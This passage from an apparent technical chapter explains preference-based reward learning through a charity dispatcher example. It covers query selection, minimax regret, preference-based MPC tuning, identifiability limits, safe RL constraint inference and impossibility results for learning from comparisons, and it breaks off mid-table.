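The learner also has to assume how reliable the expert is, and too little trust can do harm. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues simulated an expert who sometimes made mistakes. This simulated expert made more mistakes when the learner underestimated its competence. A learner that trusted the expert learned faster and soon showed more relevant behaviour, which led to fewer mistakes.

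### Choosing the next question

With a single weight, the learner can simply test the middle of the range. With several weights there is no obvious middle, so it needs some way to score possible questions. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used *volume removal*, which picks the question whose answer should remove as much of the learner's belief as possible. For two options, the expected amount is

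volume removed = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the learner's predicted probability that the expert picks the first option. The amount is largest, at 1/2, when p is 1/2. Sadigh and colleagues had a program generate pairs of driving trajectories that a car could actually follow. In a simulated driving task, their method found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories.

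But p can be 1/2 either because half of the possible weights clearly favour one option and half clearly favour the other, or because the options are so similar that the expert would have to guess. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Volume removal still works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at some other question first.

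Their alternative is to maximise the expected information, which subtracts the expert's own uncertainty about the answer. The difference is large even for the dispatcher. These three questions all have a p of 1/2 if v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 and β is 0.25:

| First recipient | Second recipient | Volume removed | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 1 week | 10 minutes, 1 week | 1/2 | 0 bits |
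| 10 minutes, 1 week | 20 minutes, 2 weeks | 1/2 | 0.26 bits |
| 10 minutes, 1 week | 40 minutes, 4 weeks | 1/2 | 0.68 bits |

The last two questions both test whether v is above 10, but the dispatcher answers the last one more reliably because its options differ more. If v is 7, their scores differ by 9 points instead of 3, so the dispatcher answers correctly 90% of the time instead of 68%. A good question therefore tests a value in the middle of the learner's beliefs about v, using options that differ a lot.

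Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in simulations and 12 people working with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. The participants found the information-based questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

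The same idea works with less structured rewards. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train several neural reward models and ask about behaviour that has a high predicted reward but on which the models disagree.

### When to stop

Every question takes up some of the expert's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost for that time from each question's expected information and stop asking when even the best question has a negative result. They prove that stopping then is optimal, because under their assumptions later questions can't be worth more than the best one available now. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the expert's time is worth, which is no easier than choosing the dispatcher's v.

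Another approach is to stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the decision. The *regret* of choosing a recipient is the gap between its score and the best available score. Because v is uncertain, the learner computes the largest regret each recipient could have for any v still in the range. It then chooses the recipient whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*.

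The next table applies the rule to the three recipients from the first section: the pantry (10 minutes, 1 week), the shelter (25 minutes, 4 weeks) and the after-school programme (42 minutes, 6 weeks). The rows show the largest possible regret, in minutes, before the first question and after each of the three error-free answers.

| Possible values of v | Pantry | Shelter | After-school programme |
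|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 68 | **23** | 32 |
| 0 to 10 | 18 | **15** | 32 |
| 5 to 10 | 18 | **3** | 7 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 7.5 | **0** | 7 |

After three answers, the learner still doesn't know whether v is 5 or 7.5, but no recipient beats the shelter in either case, so a fourth question would be pointless for this donation. If the charity doesn't mind losing up to three minutes, it can stop after two questions. A system that allocates thousands of different donations will usually need a narrower range, because the best recipient for some of them will depend on whether v is above or below 6.

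*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied minimax regret to complete reward functions. Each action in each situation had an unknown reward between two bounds, and the learner asked the expert whether the reward was above the midpoint. Regan and Boutilier point out that the expert doesn't have to think in numbers, because the learner can instead ask for a choice between two outcomes, one of which is a gamble.

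They compare the learner's current policy with the rival policy that could beat it by the most, then ask about uncertain rewards that at least one of the two collects often. They tested this method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, although the ranges of the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler method that always halved the widest range left only 15.6% of the width but reduced the regret more slowly, because much of the information it gathered didn't affect the policy.

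A larger problem, allocating computing resources to servers, had 900 unknown rewards. The learner asked about only 12% of them, and the regret was almost zero after 200 questions.

In these tests, a program answered every question without error. With real experts, the guarantee is weaker, because a single wrong answer can exclude the true reward from the range. The calculation is also slow for large problems unless the learner uses approximations. Later work in robotics reached a similar conclusion about what to ask. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites research showing that questions aimed only at reducing uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal, and that regret can be used instead.

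### Tuning a controller

Engineers have a similar problem when they set up a *model predictive controller*. The controller predicts what a machine will do over the next few steps, finds the inputs with the lowest cost, applies the first of them and repeats. Its cost function typically penalises distance from a target, large inputs and sudden changes. The engineer must choose a weight for each penalty, usually by trial and error.

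Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, let the engineer compare experiments instead. They used a method called GLISp, which Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, had developed for problems where a person can say only which of two options is better. The machine runs with several different settings, and the engineer judges whether one run was better than another, worse or about the same. GLISp then fits a smooth function J that predicts the cost of every possible setting. If setting 1 beat setting 2, the function should satisfy

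J(setting 1) ≤ J(setting 2) − σ + ε

where σ is a minimum gap and ε is a slack term that is zero if the function agrees with the answer. GLISp keeps the total slack small, so an inconsistent answer adds to the slack but doesn't make the problem impossible to solve.

The next experiment uses a setting that has a low predicted cost and is far from the settings already tried. Without the second condition, the search could miss the best settings. The engineer compares the new run with the best one so far, and the process repeats. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor and a self-driving car that had to avoid obstacles, and it found satisfactory settings in fairly few experiments. *C-GLISp* (Zhu and Bemporad, 2021) extends the method to handle limits that nobody knows in advance, such as the point at which a setting makes the machine unstable.

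Because GLISp predicts the quality of settings, the engineer doesn't have to list which features of the machine's behaviour matter. But the function applies only to that machine and task, so a different machine would require new experiments.

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fit a quadratic cost on the machine's behaviour to comparisons between trajectories. The cost adds up weighted squares and products of the machine's positions, speeds and inputs, and the controller minimises it directly. The researchers tested the method on a simulated system of three masses connected by springs, where the preferences came from a program that always chose the trajectory with the lower true cost.

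| Comparisons used for training | Correct predictions on new pairs | Average true cost of the controller (best possible weights = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

The accuracy figures are slightly inflated, because Krupa and colleagues trained 20 versions for each row and kept the one that did best on the test pairs. Even random weights predicted more than four in five comparisons correctly but produced a poor controller. The weights learned from 1,000 comparisons produced almost exactly the same behavior as the true weights, although they did not closely resemble them. So the learned weights may be a poor guide to what the expert values, even if the machine does what the expert wants.

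Comparisons can also adjust the cost function of a larger planning system. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (Masti, Basciani and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference-based cost learning. Its example assigns COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 hospitals and temporary facilities. The original cost adds up travel distances and the expense of opening temporary facilities, but people may consider the plan that minimizes this cost unfair. A neural network learns from pairwise choices between feasible plans and produces a new quadratic cost, which may depend on circumstances such as the pandemic's intensity.

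The new cost goes back into the same optimisation software, while limits such as hospital capacity remain separate, strict constraints. The system therefore can't produce a plan that exceeds a hospital's capacity, whatever the expert's answers. Masti and colleagues chose a quadratic cost because standard software can minimise it efficiently. They generated the preferences with an artificial mathematical function, so their example shows how the system works but not that people would find its plans fairer.

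### How many questions does it take?

APRIL, the 2012 system that learned a simulated cancer treatment, groups the learner's sensor and motor readings into clusters, so a person doesn't need to list the features. It describes a trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster. The trajectory's value is a weighted sum of these shares, and each ranking by the expert constrains the weights.

To choose the next trajectory, Akrour and colleagues consider every set of weights that agrees with the answers so far. Some of these rank the new trajectory above the best one yet, while others rank it below. The method estimates

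average over possible weights of max(value of new trajectory, value of best trajectory so far)

and picks the policy for which this is highest. This favours policies that might turn out to be much better than the current best. Learning the exact weights is a lower priority, as with minimax regret.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on two tasks, choosing drug doses over 12 months and driving an underpowered car up a mountain. Inverse reinforcement learning, which received an expert demonstration at the start, found the best policy after two rounds in the drug task and an average of seven in the car task. APRIL caught up after about 15 rankings in both. A general-purpose search that didn't learn the expert's preferences did not catch up in the time allowed. *Programming by Feedback*, by the same group, allowed for mistakes and needed about two comparisons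 to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to ride a simulated bicycle.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of questions by changing the environment as well as the trajectories. A delivery robot can't find out whether its user dislikes grass if none of the available routes crosses any. CRED samples different weights from its current beliefs, finds the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair with the highest expected information. It repeats this in many imagined environments, for instance with different road surfaces or objects in different places on a table, and the user compares the most informative pair overall.

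Tung and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match. With simulated users, CRED passed 0.95 after 4 questions in a moon-landing task and after 10 in a task where a robot arm carried coffee across a table. The delivery task took about 16 questions, and the final accuracy was 0.91. A rival method that stayed in one environment stopped improving at around 0.6.

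The researchers also tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. They told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so there was a correct answer to compare with. The median accuracy was 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for the delivery task. With random trajectories in random environments, it was 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference in the coffee task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier.

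The dispatcher's learner could invent recipients in the same way. This would help if, for example, all the real recipients had waited about equally long, because choices between them would reveal almost nothing about v. But experts may judge invented cases differently from real ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* warns that comparisons can be hard to evaluate in the abstract, which may bias the answers.

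These counts are low partly because the tasks are simple. In addition, most of the experts were programs that followed a formula, and the people who tested CRED had instructions. An expert whose judgement depends on something outside the list of features is harder to learn from.

### When a feature is missing

Suppose the dispatcher also cares whether a recipient has a fridge and considers a fridge worth 15 minutes of driving. The true v is still 7, but the learner's list contains only minutes and weeks. The dispatcher knows the recipients by name and knows who has a fridge, so fridges affect the answers.

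The dispatcher now prefers a pantry with a fridge (10 minutes, 2 weeks) to a shelter without one (30 minutes, 6 weeks), which suggests that v is below 5. But the dispatcher also prefers a shelter with a fridge (25 minutes, 4 weeks) to a pantry without one (10 minutes, 2 weeks), which suggests that v is above 7.5. This leaves the halving method with no possible values. A probabilistic learner treats the contradiction as the result of careless answers and becomes less certain about v, although the dispatcher hasn't made any mistakes.

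The result is worse if the missing feature is related to one on the list. For example, the recipients that have waited longest may mostly lack a fridge, because the dispatcher tends to pass them over. To reach a recipient that has waited four weeks longer but has no fridge, the dispatcher would accept only 7 × 4 − 15 = 13 extra minutes. The learner would estimate v as 13/4, or 3.25. When both recipients have fridges, the dispatcher would drive up to 28 extra minutes to reach one that has waited four weeks longer, but the system would accept only 13.

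A related problem arises when the cost formula has the wrong form. In Krupa and colleagues' second test, the simulated expert preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner, which a quadratic cost can't express exactly. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 90.6% with 20 comparisons to 94.8% with 400, then slipped to 94.2% with 1,000. The controller trained on 20 comparisons typically took 16 steps to settle, compared with 10 for random weights, even though its learned cost predicted the expert's choices better than the random weights did. With 1,000 comparisons it took 8 steps. A cost that is fairly accurate on the training trajectories can still lead the controller to a bad trajectory.

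Zhu and colleagues note that when the formula doesn't fit the answers, the expert may have been inconsistent or the formula may be too rigid. Repeating some questions can help separate these causes. If the dispatcher gives the same answer to repeated questions 95% of the time, but the best formula matches only 80% of the answers, the formula is probably missing something.

Asking the expert for a longer list may not be enough, since one of the medicinal chemists left out size, which mattered most in that chemist's selections. A more flexible formula can find patterns that nobody listed, but Biyik, Huynh and colleagues point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that less structured rewards can require a very large amount of data, at least when learned from demonstrations. Features generated automatically can also have gaps. In APRIL's mountain task,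 the trajectory ended as soon as the car reached the top, so the top was not among the features. The reward had to penalise every other place, and Akrour and colleagues say this is why inverse reinforcement learning progressed more slowly.

These warning signs appear only if the expert can see the missing feature. If each question describes the recipients only by minutes and weeks, the dispatcher can't take the fridge into account. The answers may then fit the formula perfectly, and the system will send bread to places that can't store it.

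## Can comparisons reveal how much worse one option is than another?

The learned cost function can be wrong even if the learner knows every relevant feature and the expert never errs, because each answer shows only which of two options the expert prefers. The dispatcher's formula avoids most of this problem because it measures everything in minutes of driving, but many outcomes have no such unit.

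Suppose a shelter needs bread for dinner. The bread can arrive on time (X), arrive late (Y) or not arrive at all (Z), and the dispatcher prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The charity can send a paid driver, who is always late, or a volunteer, who is on time 80% of the time and otherwise doesn't turn up. The table shows a mild and a severe cost function that both agree with the dispatcher's ranking.

| | Mild cost function | Severe cost function |
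|---|---|---|
| X: on time | 0 | 0 |
| Y: late | 1 | 1 |
| Z: no bread | 2 | 10 |
| Average for the driver (always Y) | 1 | 1 |
| Average for the volunteer (80% X, 20% Z) | 0.4 | 2.0 |

A system that minimises average cost will send the volunteer under the mild function and the driver under the severe one. If the charity limits average cost to 1, the driver meets the limit under both functions, but the volunteer meets it only under the mild one.

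Comparisons of X, Y and Z can't show which function is right, because the dispatcher would give the same three answers whenever z, the cost of Z, is above 1. The value of z matters because the volunteer's average cost is 0.2z, which makes the volunteer the better choice when z is below 5. To find z, the learner can ask about gambles or measure how consistently the dispatcher answers.

### Asking about gambles

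The learner can ask the dispatcher to choose between the driver and a volunteer who fails to turn up with probability p. If the dispatcher finds them equally good, then p × z = 1, so z is 1/p. If the dispatcher prefers the driver when p is 20%, z must be above 5, and if the dispatcher prefers the volunteer when p is 5%, z must be below 20. The next question could use a p of 10%. Each answer is still a simple choice, and the range for z shrinks as the range for v did.

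This method assumes that the dispatcher's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the dispatcher understands the probabilities. The second assumption is doubtful for rare disasters. If z were 1,000, the dispatcher would have to treat a 0.1% risk quite differently from a 0.2% risk, and misjudging the risk by a factor of two would make the estimate of z wrong by the same factor.

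The learner can avoid probabilities by asking the expert to compare two records of ten deliveries, one in which all ten were late and another in which eight were on time and two never came. This comparison also tests whether z is above or below 5, but it assumes that costs add up, so that the second missed dinner is exactly as bad as the first.

### Reading strength from consistency

A learner can infer the size of a gap in cost without using gambles if the expert sometimes makes mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1, the dispatcher picks Y over Z 73% of the time if their costs differ by 1, as in the mild function, and 99.99% of the time if they differ by 9, as in the severe one. By asking the same question many times, the learner can estimate this percentage and calculate the gap from it. The last column shows how many answers it needs to estimate the gap with a standard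 error of 0.5.

| Gap in cost | How often the expert picks the better option | Frequency of mistakes | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 in 21 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 149 | 600 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 1 in 8,100 | 32,000 |

Large gaps are therefore almost impossible to measure this way, because a dispatcher would have to say 32,000 times whether late bread is better than no bread. Adding outcomes in between would help, since nine gaps of 1 are easier to measure than one gap of 9, but the learner would still need about 1,650 answers for the same accuracy.

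To choose between the driver and the volunteer, the learner only needs to know whether the gap between Y and Z is above 4. Even so, it takes about 165 answers without a mistake to be 95% confident that it is. If z is 10, asking directly about the driver and the volunteer would decide between them in roughly 13 answers.

The method also depends on knowing exactly how consistency relates to the gap. If the dispatcher picks X over Y 73% of the time and Y over Z 99.99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts z at 10, while Thurstone's model puts it at about 7. Careless mistakes cause larger errors. Suppose z is 10, but the dispatcher clicks the wrong button in 3% of answers, whatever the question. The dispatcher would then pick Y over Z only 97% of the time, and the learner would put z at about 4.7. It would send the volunteer, estimating the average cost at 0.95 when it is 2.0.

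Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that inconsistency in people's choices is a reliable sign of how strongly they prefer something. They add that under some plausible response models, a learner can't recover the strength of a preference even if it knows the model. In one version of the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their utilities. An expert then picks the better option 67% of the time whether the utilities are 0.05 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 1. The choice matters ten times as much in the second case, but the learner can't tell the two cases apart.

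### What unlimited data leave open

If an expert would give the same answer to every question under two reward functions, the learner cannot tell them apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible when the learner has unlimited data of a given kind. They also asked whether the remaining uncertainty matters, since it is harmless if all the possible reward functions lead to the same decision.

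| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectory pieces of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Rewards for steps that never occur, the zero point, and how the total is divided among the steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of gambles over complete trajectories | All of the above, and the unit | Yes |
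| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least all of the above, and sometimes everything except the order | Not always, if outcomes are uncertain |

If experts make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their comparisons reveal more than perfect answers would. In that model, experts choose the worse option more often when the two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of mistake reveal nothing about size.

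How much an error-free expert reveals depends on what the trajectories contain. If each trajectory is a single delivery, any costs in the right order will fit the expert's answers. If a trajectory covers a week with five deliveries, the dispatcher can compare a week with one missed dinner to a week in which every dinner was late. The answer shows whether z is above or below 5. If z is above 5, no comparison of such weeks can show by how much. Longer trajectories allow finer comparisons, as long as the cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its deliveries.

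The division of the total among the steps stays open because of *potential shaping*. This gives every situation s a credit Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, with a γ of 1, a system might earn 2 points for loading the bread and lose 2 points for unloading it. The total for a complete delivery stays the same, so comparisons between complete deliveries don't change. A reward function learned from these comparisons could include a bonus for loading bread that the dispatcher doesn't care about. The bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but it will mislead anyone who reads the function as a list of the dispatcher's values.

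Rewards for steps that never occur are a problem if the environment changes. If the charity has never delivered at night, answers about its past deliveries can't show how bad it is to wake the shelter's staff. Once night deliveries begin, the system will rely on whatever reward the learning algorithm happened to assign to them.

Comparisons don't set a zero point for the scores, which matters whenever there is a limit. Pukdee and colleagues note that adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged. But adding 5 to every cost would put both the driver and the volunteer over the limit of 1. A system that must respect a limit needs information besides comparisons, such as which outcomes the expert considers acceptable.

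### Learning a safety limit

In *safe reinforcement learning*, a system maximises its reward while keeping its average total cost below a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) learns both the cost function and the limit from an expert's judgements. The expert compares the safety of two trajectories and labels each as safe or unsafe.

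The standard method treats a label as one more comparison, between the trajectory and an imaginary one that lies exactly at the limit. If the imaginary trajectory has a learned cost of 0 and the real one has a learned cost of C, then

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

Real safety costs are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning most trajectories have low costs and a few have very high ones. For instance, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. The Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric spread of costs because it is trained to get the order right. Suppose nine trips have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 30, for an average of 3. A cost function that assigns 8 to the bad trip and 0 to the others ranks all ten correctly, but its average is 0.8. If the limit were 1, the system would wrongly be classified as safe.

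Li and colleagues add a *dead zone*, a margin δ that the cost of an unsafe trajectory should exceed:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − C))

They prove that, from the same starting point, training with the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost than training without it. This makes the tail heavier but doesn't guarantee the right size. The method therefore collects some new labels while the policy learns and adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. Another term in the training objective favours cost functions with more spread-out values, which give the policy a clearer signal to learn from.

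They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot had to reach a target, push a box or press a button, and every collision cost 1. Each method received 20,000 answers. The table shows the average true cost of the resulting policies and of a robot trained on the true costs.

| Task | Limit | Standard model | With dead zone | Trained on true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
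| Reach a target | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push a box | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Press a button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The standard model exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, while the dead-zone method stayed within it in all six. The extra safety reduced reward only slightly in the target and button tasks. In the box task, however, the robot trained with the dead-zone method earned about a third less reward than the one trained on the true costs.

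The two cost models were about equally accurate in these three tasks. In the button task, the standard model was right slightly more often (82% versus 80%), but its policy exceeded the limit by more than a quarter. Accurate predictions did not guarantee good behaviour, as was also the case with the controllers of Krupa and colleagues.

The dead zone alone did not keep the average cost within the limit. Without the new labels during training, the average cost was 22.7 in the target task and 37.5 in the box task. A starting δ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 changed little and 2 made the robot too cautious. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy in the target task, keeping the standard model and setting a stricter limit. This reduced the cost but gave a worse balance between safety and reward. It would also require someone to know the limit as a number.

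In these robot tasks, a program gave all the answers, using the true costs and without error. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work with a real expert, who would have to give thousands of judgements and apply the same standard of safety throughout. A smaller test with a language model did use human judgements. Another AI model judged the resulting model's answers more harmless than a reference answer 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for a model trained with the standard method.

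A related problem arises when a system must combine what it has learned about safety with the reward for a new task. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider comparisons by many people who want different things but all dislike unsafe behaviour. They prove that a reward learned from unlimited comparisons ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if the penalty for an unsafe step is large enough. For example, if a trajectory has 60 steps and everyone values each step at between −1 and 1 point, a penalty above 120 points is enough.

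But the order doesn't determine how much weight to give the learned reward relative to the new one. Someone has to choose that weight, and Lin and Brown found that the results depended strongly on it. They avoid the choice by learning a set of skills from the comparisons instead of adding rewards together. Each skill is a way of behaving that some of the people prefer, so it should be safe. For a new task, the system learns only when to use each skill. In their simulations, this greatly reduced safety costs, and the system performed about as well as one trained with the true safety costs. The approach can only work if some combination of the existing skills can do the new task.

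### An impossibility result

Zhao and colleagues prove that a learner can do badly even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Their result concerns language models, but a small version works for the dispatcher. Suppose the system has to follow plan A, B or C on three equally common kinds of day that it can't tell apart. The utilities are as follows:

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
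| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total, although it is not the best plan on any day. A learner given only the rankings has no information about how close C comes to the best plan each day. One common rule, the *Borda count*, gives a plan 2 points for each first place and 1 point for each second place. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so A wins under this rule. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the usual way of training language models on comparisons is equivalent to this rule.

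A different rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth 0.1 on each day instead of 0.9, all the rankings would stay the same, but A would be the best plan. Any rule that always picks the same plan from these rankings must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. This is the same difficulty as in the choice between the driver and the volunteer, because not knowing which day it is makes every plan a gamble.

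The general proof shows that this loss can be large. Suppose a language model has m strategies for answering questions, such as replying directly or checking its work, and can't always tell which questions need which strategy. For m = 100, the proof sorts the questions into ten groups that look alike to the model, each with a different top-ranked strategy. Whatever the model learns from the rankings, it must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than a tenth of the time.

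Suppose that questions in that favourite's group get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from any other strategy, while all other questions get about 0.01 from any strategy. These utilities fit the rankings if tiny differences break the ties. Always using that favourite would give an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The trained model gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so always using the favourite is almost six times as good. This ratio grows at least in proportion to √m as m grows.

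This is a worst-case result. The proof constructs the utilities based on what the algorithm does with the rankings, so it doesn't show how often such utilities occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues suggest one realistic case, in which a model backtracks to check its reasoning. Backtracking makes an answer longer and is often unnecessary, but it sometimes corrects a wrong answer, so it resembles plan C.

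To test whether comparisons discourage backtracking, researchers generated two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, one with backtracking and one without. An AI model standing in for a human judge usually preferred the answer without backtracking. But because both answers were correct, the test left out the cases where backtracking is most useful. It shows how comparisons could discourage a good strategy, but not how much worse a model would perform overall.

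### When order or a few numbers are enough

Many decisions don't require knowing the size of the gaps. If each action's outcome is certain and the system only has to pick one action, a ranking is enough. A ranking can also settle some choices between gambles. If two volunteers are on time for every dinner they don't miss, the one who misses 10% of dinners is better than the one who misses 20%, whatever z is. Where the size does matter, a rough estimate may be enough, as it was for v.

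Zhao and colleagues point out that their result no longer holds if the learner also gets a few numerical answers, which could identify especially poor options or measure how strong a particular preference is. They cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor for any number of strategies. With m strategies, the number of numerical answers it needs grows with the square of log m, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 only quadruples it. They also suggest asking people to call two options equal unless one is much better, which works if the task has a fairly clear line between success and failure.

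Two rough bounds would settle many of the dispatcher's cases. Suppose a missed dinner is at least as bad as 10 late ones but no worse than 50. The charity should then send the driver if the volunteer would miss more than 10% of dinners, and the volunteer if they would miss less than 2%. The learner only needs to ask about volunteers who fall between 2% and 10%.

Chen and colleagues' test gives some evidence that bounds help in practice. Doctors planning radiotherapy often already have limits in mind, such as covering at least 90% of the tumour and ideally 95%. The system treats each stated bound as an imprecise measurement of what the expert wants, so the expert can start with a rough number and revise it after seeing which plans are possible.

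For one patient, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder 457.8 centigrays of radiation. By setting bounds, the expert found a better plan on both measures, with 96.0% coverage and 436.2 centigrays. With pairwise comparisons, the expert struggled to find anything better than 89.0% and 556.3 centigrays. But doctors are used to working with dose limits, and a dispatcher who has never weighed missed dinners against late ones may find the bounds of 10 and 50 as hard to state as v.

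## What if the expert's rule spans many cases, or the expert cannot decide?

So far, the dispatcher has judged each donation separately and has always been able to pick a recipient. But a dispatcher may also have a rule about the month as a whole, such as giving every district a fair share of the deliveries. Some choices may also be so hard that the dispatcher has no real answer. Flanigan and Si model both problems mathematically. They prove that a learner can completely miss a rule about the whole month, however many single cases it asks about.

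### Priorities that rank whole policies

In their model, a person has several *priorities*, each of which ranks complete policies instead of single decisions. The dispatcher might care about short drives and about fair shares for the districts. The dispatcher can use either priority to rank the policies "send everything north" and "alternate between north and south". Priority j gives a policy F the utility uⱼ(F) and has a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1.

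A pairwise comparison concerns only one case, so the person has to work out what each priority implies for it. Suppose the question is whether donation x should go north or south. The dispatcher can imagine some policy F for all the other donations, hold it fixed and change only the decision about x:

gapⱼ(F) = uⱼ(F with x sent north) − uⱼ(F with x sent south)

If this gap is the same for every F, the priority is *perfectly separable*. Short drives are an example, because sending x north saves the same number of minutes wherever the other donations go. For other priorities, the gap depends on F, and the person has to combine the gaps for all possible policies into one number, such as their average. The weighted numbers for all the priorities then determine the answer. Flanigan and Si prove that models such as Bradley–Terry are the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable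 and the person is never undecided.

### How a fair share disappears from the answers

Suppose a month has only two donations, and the fair-share priority gives a utility of 1 if each district gets one and 0 if one district gets both. The learner asks the expert where the first donation should go. North is better by 1 if the second donation goes south, and south is better by 1 if it goes north. The question doesn't specify where the second donation goes, and the two gaps average out to zero. The same happens when the learner asks about the second donation, so fairness affects neither answer.

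Now suppose that the north is closer and that the dispatcher also cares a little about short drives:

| Plan for the month | Fair shares (weight 0.9) | Short drives (weight 0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both north | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | **0.95** |
| Both south | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because fairness cancels out, the dispatcher tends to answer "north" both times. The learner infers that only short drives matter and sends everything north. That plan is worth 0.10, while the best plan is worth 0.95. If the dispatcher cares more about fairness and puts a weight of 0.99 on it and 0.01 on short drives, the learner still sends everything north, and the plan is worth only 0.01.

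The general theorem concerns *perfectly inseparable* priorities, for which half of the possible policies for the other cases favour one option, half favour the alternative, and the gap between the options is always the same size. Removing such a priority changes only how consistent the person's answers seem. Even unlimited answers therefore can't narrow down its weight, which could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Knowing in advance that the person might have such a priority doesn't help.

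The theorem has three further conditions. The person must always pick one option, although the choice may be noisy. Adding a priority must not change how the existing ones trade off against each other, which is true of a weighted sum. And the person must treat all possible policies for the other cases alike.

The gaps can cancel even when they differ in size. With four donations a month, the sizes differ, but every arrangement of the other three donations that favours the north has a mirror image that favours the south by the same amount.

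Treating all policies alike is harder to accept, because a real dispatcher knows roughly where the bread has been going. If most of it has gone north, the dispatcher may answer "south" to restore the balance. These answers do contain evidence of fairness, but a learner that scores each donation separately will mistake it for a general preference for the south and send everything there.

Something similar happens if the fair shares are unequal. Suppose the north should get 55% of the deliveries, and a plan loses points for the squared distance from each district's share. Sending the first donation north gains 0.6 if the second goes south and loses 0.4 if the second goes north. On average, sending it north gains 0.1, and the same is true for the second donation. A learner that assumes separable priorities will again send both donations north, although one each is much closer to 55%. The mistake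 would not show up in the data, because such a learner can fit these answers perfectly.

Flanigan and Si show that other common ideas of fairness, such as the rule that nobody should receive too little in the long run, have the same problem. Their examples are tiny invented tasks, so they don't show how much harm the problem causes in practice. Counting the weeks since a recipient's last delivery also adds some of the history to each question. A question could even state that the north has had 14 of the month's 20 deliveries, so the dispatcher can consider the shares. That helps less if the right choice depends on donations that haven't arrived yet.

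### Torn or indifferent

A dispatcher who can't choose between two recipients may not care which one gets the bread, or may care a great deal about both. Flanigan and Si separate these states by adding up the evidence for each option on its own instead of subtracting one from the other straight away. If s₁ is the weighted evidence for the shelter and s₂ the weighted evidence for the pantry, the dispatcher is

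- *indifferent* if s₁ + s₂ is below a threshold,
- *in conflict* if s₁ + s₂ reaches that threshold but the difference between s₁ and s₂ is less than a certain fraction of their sum, and
- able to decide in all other cases.

With the threshold and the fraction both set to 0.25, three invented cases come out like this:

| Evidence for the shelter | Evidence for the pantry | Sum | Difference | State |
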